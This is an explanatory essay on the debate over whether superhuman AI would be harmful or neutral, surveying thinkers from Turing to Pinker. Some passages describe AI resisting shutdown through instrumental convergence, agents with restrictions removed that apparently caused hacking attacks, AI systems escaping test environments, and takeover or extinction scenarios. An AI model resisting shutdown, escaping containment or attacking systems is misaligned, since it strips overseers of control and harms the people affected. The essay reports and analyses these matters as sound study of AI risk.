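# Whether AI that outsmarts humans, perhaps far in the future, would be harmful or neutral

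## What the question asks

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, from proving theorems to planning a campaign or persuading a stranger. "Superintelligence" means the same thing, though it usually implies that the AI is better by a wide margin. Nobody has built such a system, but scientists and philosophers have argued since the early 1950s about what it would do to humanity. Some expect harm, possibly including human extinction. Others expect great benefit, or see no reason for alarm because they think such a machine is far off and its effects can't be foreseen.

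### What counts as outsmarting people

Computers have beaten the best humans at single tasks for decades. The chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives later examples, including the board games Go and shogi, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein more accurately than the most capable scientists. The margin can be huge. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives the example of AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind revealed in 2017. After less than 24 hours of training, with no human games to learn from, it decisively beat the reigning computer chess champion. The paper predicts with great confidence that AlphaZero would win a hundred games against all the world's grandmasters before they won one, even if they worked as a team and had a whole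 day for each move.

An AI system can outperform people at one task and be incompetent at others. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a common scale that compares a system with people one task at a time. A system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, "expert" if more than 90%, "virtuoso" if more than 99%, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, rates as superhuman at Go and not even competent at anything else. The argument about danger concerns systems that would be far ahead of people both in how well they perform tasks and in how many tasks they can do.

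Present systems no longer fit the chess pattern. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has recently, among other things, constructed a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem (a question about the equations that describe flowing fluids), moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system. AI's abilities are now broad, and deep in some areas, but it still falls short of beating the best humans at nearly everything.

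In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly counts behaviour as intelligent when it is complex and helps to reach goals. Under such definitions, outsmarting someone means being better at getting what you want, including when the other person wants something else. It does not require wisdom, kindness or consciousness. The *capability gap* is how far AI exceeds humans in this kind of intelligence, across many kinds of task.

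Writers use different definitions of AI that outsmarts humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a human. Surveys of AI researchers often use the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold for "superintelligence", which they define as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. AI could meet the lowest of these thresholds years before the highest, so two people who predict different dates may not disagree.

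In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, warns that people may lose control to superhuman AI. At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked him how a system with no conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She argues that a machine can be quicker or more accurate than any person without being more than a person, and she thinks the label leads people to undervalue what humans are.

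Vallor has a point about the word. In this debate it refers only to performance at tasks, but it can easily sound like praise. Her objection doesn't settle whether such AI would be dangerous, and she doesn't claim that it does. She shares Bengio's concern about putting powerful, unpredictable systems into critical infrastructure and defence. Empathy and moral intelligence are what people would most want in a machine that could out-plan them, so their absence is not reassuring.

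### When it comes, what it does, and what to do now

People in this debate often conflate when superhuman AI will come, what it would do to people, and what anyone should do about it now. For example, someone who says "Superhuman AI is centuries away, so it isn't dangerous" is drawing a conclusion about its effects from a claim about its date.

In *Superintelligence survey*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) separates the question of when, if ever, AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks from the question of whether that will be a good thing. He also urges people to ask what future they want and try to create it, instead of waiting to see what happens.

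The date and the effect can vary independently, as four imaginary futures show.

| Arrival | Dangerous | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten years | A company builds it and people lose control of it for good | Companies sell it like other software, and people live about as well as before |
| In three hundred years | Our descendants build it and lose control of it for good | Our descendants build it and live about as well as their parents did |

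None of the four contains a contradiction. Finding out which row the world is in would not tell anyone the column. (A longer wait might give people time to prepare, and preparation might change the outcome. That is a good reason to care about the date, but it is a different thing from saying that distance makes the machine harmless.)

Some people have held less obvious combinations of views about timing and harm. At the time of the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, most people on record as worried about superhuman AI guessed that it was at least decades away. They wanted safety research to start anyway, because it might take decades too. Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI may be less than a decade off, but they also take seriously the idea that it will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Effects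 of that size would be far from catastrophic, though not quite neutral, since the internet changed a great deal.

The claim about what to do now is also separate from the claim about whether AI would be harmful. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out people's arguments about AI risk as chains of steps, and one of them starts from the premise that the risk is centuries away. On this argument, nothing done today is likely to change the outcome, and the people alive at the time will be better placed to act. Since there are also severe threats right now, AI should not dominate today's priorities. The argument doesn't include the claim that AI would be harmless, so a person could accept every step and still expect AI to kill everyone centuries from now.

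*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, sorts objections in much the same way. It lists "Too Far" under priorities, next to "Something Else is More Important". It lists "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic" under technical objections, because that is a claim about how the machines would behave.

### Neutral is not the same as uncertain

A *neutral effect* leaves humanity about as well off as before. An *uncertain effect* may turn out very good or very bad, and nobody knows which. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a person may decline to say "harmful".

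Not knowing whether AI that outsmarts humans would do harm or good is different from thinking it would be neutral. A sealed letter that may hold a bill or a cheque has an uncertain effect on your bank balance, whereas a neutral letter, such as a blank sheet of paper, would have no effect.

The sealed letter can be worth the same as the blank sheet in one sense, its *expected value*, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the letter is equally likely to hold a cheque for £1,000 or a bill for £1,000, its expected value is 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000, which is zero. If the bill is for £5,000 instead, the expected value drops to minus £2,000, although you know no more than before about which one is inside. So you can't conclude that the expected value is zero just because the outcome is unknown. You also need assumptions about the amounts and their probabilities.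 Even when the expected value is zero, you will end up either richer or poorer.

This is why dividing people into optimists and pessimists about AI is misleading. Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence* points out that the people who worry most also believe a superintelligence with the right goals could be incredibly good for the world. They expect either great benefit or great harm, and doubt that the effect would be neutral.

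### Good or bad for whom

The measure here is the good of humanity, meaning people alive now and those who come after them. Other measures give different answers. A machine might enrich the company that owns it while leaving most people worse off, or it might be excellent by its own standards. sive.rs' notes on *Life 3.0*, Tegmark's 2017 book, include a scenario in which AIs phase humans out through a global one-child policy, treat the last generations very well, and carry on as humanity's "worthy descendants". Some people may feel better about that ending than about others, but it is still human extinction.

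In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find that both people who worry about AI and their critics use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues propose keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more broadly to include outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. In this broader sense, an *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an irreversible collapse or loss of control.

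Two other terms cover cases where no one has to die. *Disempowerment* is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. *Domination* is being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is never used against you, like a servant whose kind master could do anything to him. People disagree about whether humanity would be harmed if it were dominated but comfortable, and forecasts of AI's abilities can't settle this because the disagreement is about values.

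### From Turing to the present dispute

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the worry in two BBC radio talks. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the discussion programme *The '51 Society*, he told listeners to expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951, he asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He thought that even if they could keep it subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species.

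Turing then compared the danger with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us. He said that hardly anyone disputes that this could happen in theory, but nobody worries about it because people feel that it would take several million years. He thought the danger from machines was closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a fair cause of anxiety.

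Turing thought such a machine was remote and worrying, but the statistician I. J. Good expected one soon and thought humanity needed it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good meant a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often omit. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within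 the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that isn't evidence for or against his other claims.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public. It argued that a superintelligence would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals. In early 2015, AI researchers and experts in law, economics and risk signed an open letter calling for "robust and beneficial" AI (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). The letter was mild, but the headlines about it were alarmist. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter remarkably even-handed and criticized the journalists who covered it.

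The dispute intensified in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a future Nobel laureate, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who in a 2024 interview called the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and she said the whole subject distracts from more important things. Her doubt about the harm and her concern about distraction are separate objections, and either could be right without the other.

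### Alignment and two theses about goals

Much of the argument about effects concerns what a superhuman AI would be trying to do. *Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend it to have. A *misaligned goal* is one that the system pursues but its makers did not intend. The usual illustration is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and could no longer eat.

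The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom set out in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't predict which ones engineers are likely to build.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. An AI whose goal is to count grains of sand has a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't value its own existence, since it can't count anything once it is off.

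Most people who have argued about superhuman AI lean towards one of three views. The first is that it is distant and its effects are unknown, so there is no reason to call it dangerous. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared this concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People who hold the second view may expect such AI quite soon, but they think greater intelligence brings no motive to harm anyone. The third view is that the capability gap is itself dangerous, whenever it opens, because humanity's future would then depend on the AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

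## The view that superhuman AI is distant and its effects unknown

Andrew Ng's remark about Mars is the best-known expression of the view that superhuman AI is too distant and too obscure to call dangerous. There is a serious argument behind the joke:

1. Nobody knows a method that leads to superhuman AI.
2. Nobody can analyse a machine that nobody has designed. An engineer can work out from the drawings where a bridge will fail, but not if there are no drawings.
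3. So anyone who says what superhuman AI would do, good or bad, is guessing.
4. So people should attend to the harm that AI does now, which they can observe and reduce.

Anyone who accepts this view should distrust a promise that superintelligence will cure every disease as much as a warning that it will kill everyone. Its defenders hold it for different reasons, and several accept only part of it.

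### No known path

In February 2015, when Ng was building AI for the Chinese search company Baidu, he told an interviewer that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). In a few hundred years people might be dying on a polluted Mars, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about that today. AI might also turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he said that was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it. Ng didn't claim that superhuman AI would be harmless. When he repeated the comparison a year later, he said he had no objection to committees that study the subject but didn't want to be on one, according to Fortune (2016).

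Ng expected a long wait for technical reasons. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had by then been trained on nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that humans learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need ideas nobody had yet. In an interview with Fortune (2015), he said the main limitation was that most successful AI used supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to match an input to an output. He called this a very narrow form of learning.

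That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2015, but it is now out of date. The large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots learn mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, with nobody labelling the answers. This is close to the kind of learning that Ng said researchers had not worked out. Machines still need far more text than people do, as Ng said, but they have become good translators anyway.

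In February 2026, Ng still said that artificial general intelligence was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. That August, on stage with Geoffrey Hinton in Las Vegas, he gave a different reason than in 2015. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports him saying that people have a massive amount of context that AI lacks, from decades of conversations and from knowing their own businesses. He saw no plausible path for AI to close that gap "for many decades". Context looks easier to supply than a missing algorithm, since a company can give an AI system its records and emails, but much of what an experienced person knows has never been written down.

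In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argued against assuming that recent progress will continue. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. On that trend, a $400 iPod would have held 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year held 256. Growth stopped once a device could hold any reasonable person's music and photos. Brooks thought the success of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, was an isolated event that had taken 30 years to arrive. More such events might come, but no law governed how often. One came within about five years, with LLMs, so his warning about trends was sound but was little help in predicting how long the next advance would take.

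### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with data. His team couldn't build a program that passed an eighth-grade science test from New York State. They then opened the problem to everyone, with a $50,000 award. According to Inverse, 8,000 teams competed and none scored above 60%, even though they only had to answer the multiple-choice questions.

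In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for their long and significant contributions to the field. The survey's only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the answers of the 80 fellows (41%) who replied.

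| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within ten years | 0% |
| Between ten and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and presented the result as evidence that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell, who was among the most worried people in the field, had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could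 equally have written the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the poll as unique data on a subject that needed data. But the poll only recorded when 80 researchers, asked in 2016, expected superintelligence to arrive, and forecasts since then have put it much sooner.

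Etzioni also had a reason for calm that didn't depend on when superhuman AI might arrive. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his complaint that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". If he is right, superintelligence need not be a threat even if it arrived tomorrow.

### A machine nobody has designed

Brooks gave the fullest defence of the claim that nobody can analyse superhuman AI in advance. In his example, someone brings Isaac Newton to the present and hands him an iPhone. Newton could watch it play films, do arithmetic and light up the dark, but he wouldn't know how it worked, so he couldn't tell what its limits were. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, or assume that it would work forever, as prisms do, and never guess that it needed charging.

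Brooks thinks people who fear artificial general intelligence are in Newton's position. Nobody knows how to build it or whether it can exist, and "its properties are completely unknown". People arguing about it therefore tend to treat it as "powerful without limit", a claim that no observation could disprove. When Brooks doubted the danger, people told him he didn't understand how powerful the machine would be, and he replied that this is not an argument.

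He's right that it isn't. But Newton would have both overestimated and underestimated what the phone could do. He might have thought it could do alchemy, and he surely wouldn't have guessed that it could find its position using satellites. So if we don't know a machine's limits, that doesn't give us a reason to think they are low.

Some claims can also be true of a machine whatever its design. Brooks makes one himself when he says that nothing in the universe is without limit. Another is that a machine can't achieve its goal once somebody has switched it off. People who worry about AI rely heavily on such general claims, and each needs to be tested separately.

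Brooks also makes a prediction that is hard to reconcile with complete ignorance. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, in a world already full of lesser machine intelligences. Some "really grumpy" machines would come first, then more belligerent ones, long before any evil superintelligence, so people would have plenty of experience and would adjust both the machines and their surroundings. He accepts that there may be challenges, but not that they will be sudden. This could well be true, and the history of technology offers some support. But it is a forecast about machines that nobody has designed, and if Brooks can make such a forecast, the people he criticises can too.

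The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more modest case for not looking too far ahead. In a passage that Jotwell quotes, they write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". They reject the idea of a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence, so they see no need to look beyond the next stage. They think people will be better able to anticipate the effects of superintelligence, if it comes, when it is nearer. This approach is sensible as long as they are right about takeoff, but if the final advance to superintelligence took months, people would have little time to act on what they could then foresee.

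### How slowly technology spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is a tool and that people should stop treating it like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

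The prediction rests on diffusion, the process by which people and organisations adopt an invention and reorganise their work around it. An AI system can do well on a test and still be too unreliable for a hospital, and organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes can kill. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". On catastrophic risks, he thinks "we have work to do but we're on track".

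Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis doesn't depend on AI being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they observe that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, apparently because the model had disappointed some people. They find this strange and suggest that those readers might not have understood the thesis.

Brooks has reached similar conclusions from a career in robotics. His August 2026 *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* distinguishes the speeds of research, hype, deployment and economic change, which he thinks people constantly mix up. By his account, a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A gold rush follows, with a major improvement every six months or so, and the changes feel dramatic. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and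 hardware takes longer. He first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis were still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. A technology reshapes the world economy only after more than fifty years of deployment at scale. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that he was making the "this time is different" mistake.

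The evidence so far fits part of this view. People have taken up AI much faster than Brooks's twenty years would suggest. Buntz cites a RAND finding that the share of American students from middle school to college who use AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, though this kind of product reached the public only at the end of 2022. But AI's effect on the economy has been slow, as Brooks and Narayanan would expect. When Gallup asked laid-off workers in early 2026 why they had lost their jobs, 1% mentioned AI or automation.

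A laboratory could build superhuman AI decades before most factories used it, so slow adoption is not evidence about how soon AI will outperform people. Slow adoption would affect the danger only if it also limited what such a system had the power to do.

### Brooks's scorecard

Unlike most people who make forecasts about AI, Brooks tracks how accurate his are. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his latest yearly review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". He updated the tables mid-year in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. These are some of the entries for robotics and AI.

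| Prediction from 2018 | Brooks's date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Partly met; Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| A robot that physically helps old people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
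| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans | Not before 2050 | Open |

His best prediction was his first, in 2018, that the next big thing would be something researchers had already published papers about. The key paper behind LLMs had appeared in 2017, though he admits he had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs.

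Brooks's record deserves respect, but it is weaker evidence about superhuman AI than it seems. Most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than", so they can fail only if something arrives early. Most also concern machines with bodies, though a machine could plan better than every human general without any physical skill. Robots have progressed slowly, while AI has moved fastest at intellectual work such as mathematics and programming, about which Brooks made few dated predictions.

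His examples from 2017 are also out of date. He wrote that a program which could label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Any current chatbot can answer that. But his general warning still applies. A machine's success at one task is weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's success would be.

### Present harms, and the harm of the chase

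Many people who hold this view object that talk about superintelligence draws attention away from other problems. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Those problems included programs that reproduce racial and gender bias, violence by military robots, and injuries from self-driving cars and surgical machines. Ng went further, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

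Ng has since become less worried about AI's effect on jobs. By August 2026 he thought the story about jobs "gets blown out of proportion", and he cited a survey of laid-off workers in which AI had replaced 1.4%. But he has grown more suspicious of the people who spread fear. He now says leading AI companies promote alarm to win laws against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for free.

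Baum doubts that people have to choose between present and future dangers. Stopping a military drone from killing civilians and stopping a stock-trading superintelligence from attacking people both require ways to prevent a machine from causing harmful side effects while it pursues its goal. Better links between governments and AI researchers would also help with both. If he's right, the charge that one danger distracts from the other applies more to headlines and speeches than to research.

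The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport agrees that superintelligence is far off but thinks pursuing it is already dangerous. He wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) in response to employees of the AI company Anthropic who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport says that nobody has any idea how to create such a machine or whether it is possible, and that making LLMs larger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the companies' hope that AI will design its own successors as a "trope" from the 1960s, when I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion.

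But Newport thinks people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do. His example is a series of hacking attacks on the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 that resulted from experiments at OpenAI. In Newport's account, OpenAI was desperate to do well on a hacking test, so it took a common kind of AI agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many copies into a poorly isolated environment. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the motorway, hoping one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on this way, and he thinks ordinary safety rules would prevent it.

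Newport's point about the pursuit of superintelligence holds whether or not anyone ever achieves it. His argument that nobody will achieve it soon is weaker. An idea from the 1960s can be right, and he gives no reason why AI could not speed up research on AI. He also blames the attacks entirely on reckless people. At the Las Vegas event, Hinton instead concluded from recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments that the systems were "doing things people did not intend them to do". Both can be true, since a careless experiment may still reveal something about the system.

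### A problem we can expect to solve

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) also argues against worrying, but not on the grounds that we know too little. He accepts that AI will probably reach human-level intelligence eventually and that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. He denies that this is a reason to slow down, because people can rationally expect to solve some problems that are still unsolved.

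Agar classes the control of superintelligence with problems that existing work can be expected to solve, such as extending the range of electric cars. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Even if nobody could then make a battery good for 600, planners would have been right to assume that somebody soon would, because designers only had to keep doing the kinds of things they were already doing. Bringing back a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the Cretaceous is a different kind of problem. Time travel may break no law of physics, but no existing trend leads towards it, so it would be odd to start preparing for the dinosaur's arrival.

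His reason is that the ability to act in the world comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't plan a trip there. Agar calls such systems clumsy agents, and he expects the first AIs with goals of their own to be clumsy too. If a cleaning robot starts ramming people, its owners will notice and fix it. If an AI that studies cancer forms the goal of giving people cancer, it will probably reveal this by recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Programmers will have many chances to correct bad goals before any system is skilled enough to do great harm, and unlike parents they can rewrite the code. As the systems improve, they will also restrain each other.

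Agar accepts that if a superintelligence decided to kill everyone, people could probably do little to stop it. He thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support this claim but not the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce such a machine. He considers the risk low but above zero, and compares it to the risk of a heart attack on a morning jog, which a sensible person accepts for the benefits.

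The weak point in Agar's argument is the comparison with batteries. A designer can drive a car until it stops and measure the range. With AI, early tests all use systems too weak to do much damage, and good behaviour from a weak system may not carry over to a strong one. People have noticed the recent escapes from test environments and can learn from them, as Agar predicted. But he needs to show that the lessons will still apply when the systems are no longer clumsy. His analogy with raising children doesn't show this, because children don't grow up to be far more capable than everyone else combined.

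### What the view has to assume

The main defenders of this view have mostly kept to it, and Ng and Brooks both restated their positions in 2026. Ng's estimate has fallen from hundreds or thousands of years to decades, but he may not have changed his mind, because the 2015 estimate was about AI turning evil and the 2026 one was about AI matching people. Etzioni later listed warning signs that would show human-level AI was close, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, which gives people a way to check. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, though Brooks would not count them as fully self-driving because remote staff still help when they get stuck.

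None of these people says that superhuman AI would have a neutral effect. Ng allows that it might turn evil one day, Agar thinks there is a small risk of extinction and a large expected benefit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect even normal AI to transform society. Their views imply a neutral effect only if someone adds two assumptions.

One assumption behind this view is that a distant effect can be ignored. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, objects that nobody would ignore an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Relying on this assumption also requires knowing that superhuman AI is distant, and not knowing how to build something is poor evidence that it is far away. Dafoe and Russell give the example of Lord Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the prospect of extracting energy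 from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

This view also assumes that when nobody can tell whether an effect will be good or bad, the two possibilities cancel out. That assumption requires a judgement about how likely each is and how much is at stake, and someone who says that all claims about superhuman AI are guesses has no basis for that judgement.

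## The view that greater intelligence brings no motive to harm

Etzioni's complaint that people equate intelligence with autonomy applies no matter when superhuman AI arrives. People who agree with him expect such AI to be neutral or useful by default, and expect any harm to come from the people who use it.

People defend this view with three arguments. The first is that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, which machines never went through. The second is that a clever agent gains more from peace and trade than from conflict. The third is that a clever enough mind would come to see what is right and do it. The first and third conflict if the first is taken to mean that intelligence has no effect on goals, since the third assumes that intelligence improves them.

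### Where the wish to dominate comes from

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version of the argument about evolution in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which he adapted for the Popular Science article *We’re told to fear robots*. Pinker says fearing a takeover by smarter machines makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle. He thinks people who fear a takeover are reasoning from history. Humans used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate other animals, and technologically advanced societies enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, so these people expect a smarter machine to do the same to us.

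Pinker describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal that comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans have both intelligence and a drive to dominate because natural selection is a competition, and it favoured ancestors who dominated rivals and amassed resources. A designed machine need not have that drive. Pinker suggests it could just as easily think like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

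Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made the same case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to rule. Their best evidence is that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Both sexes belong to the same intelligent species, so intelligence can't explain the difference. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence.

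Elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to dominate. But evolution may not be the only source of dangerous behaviour. If instrumental convergence holds, an AI could resist being switched off without any evolved urge to survive.

Engineers also design modern AI only in a loose sense. They train it by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well, and much of what it learns from is text by humans, who do have the urge to dominate. Something like selection may also act on the finished systems. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect states to demand AI that serves their interests, and expect those that don't prioritise power to lose influence to those that do.

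Pinker's claim that goals come from outside intelligence is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses as a step towards the opposite conclusion. If intelligence and goals are separate, a superhuman AI could be selfless or bent on conquest, and you couldn't tell which from its intelligence. So the argument shows that intelligence doesn't imply hostility, but not that the effect of superhuman AI would be neutral. LeCun and Zador don't say it would be. They expect people to turn AI into weapons, and their worst case is a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots under human command.

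### Misunderstanding an order

Pinker also rejects the fear that an AI would do harm by accident, as in the story of King Midas. In these scenarios, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and one told to make people happy might put everyone on a dopamine drip. He calls such scenarios self-refuting. They require humans who can design an all-powerful AI but are foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. Pinker says a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy, because interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence.

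Chatbots usually understand what people mean, which largely supports Pinker on this point. But by his own distinction, understanding a wish is different from sharing it. A good tax lawyer may know what the legislators intended and still use the wording against them. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about AI, which might recognise what its designers want and still follow the objectives they gave it.

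Pinker has kept to his view. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, but he stood by his description of most doom scenarios as "preposterous". Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), calling Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

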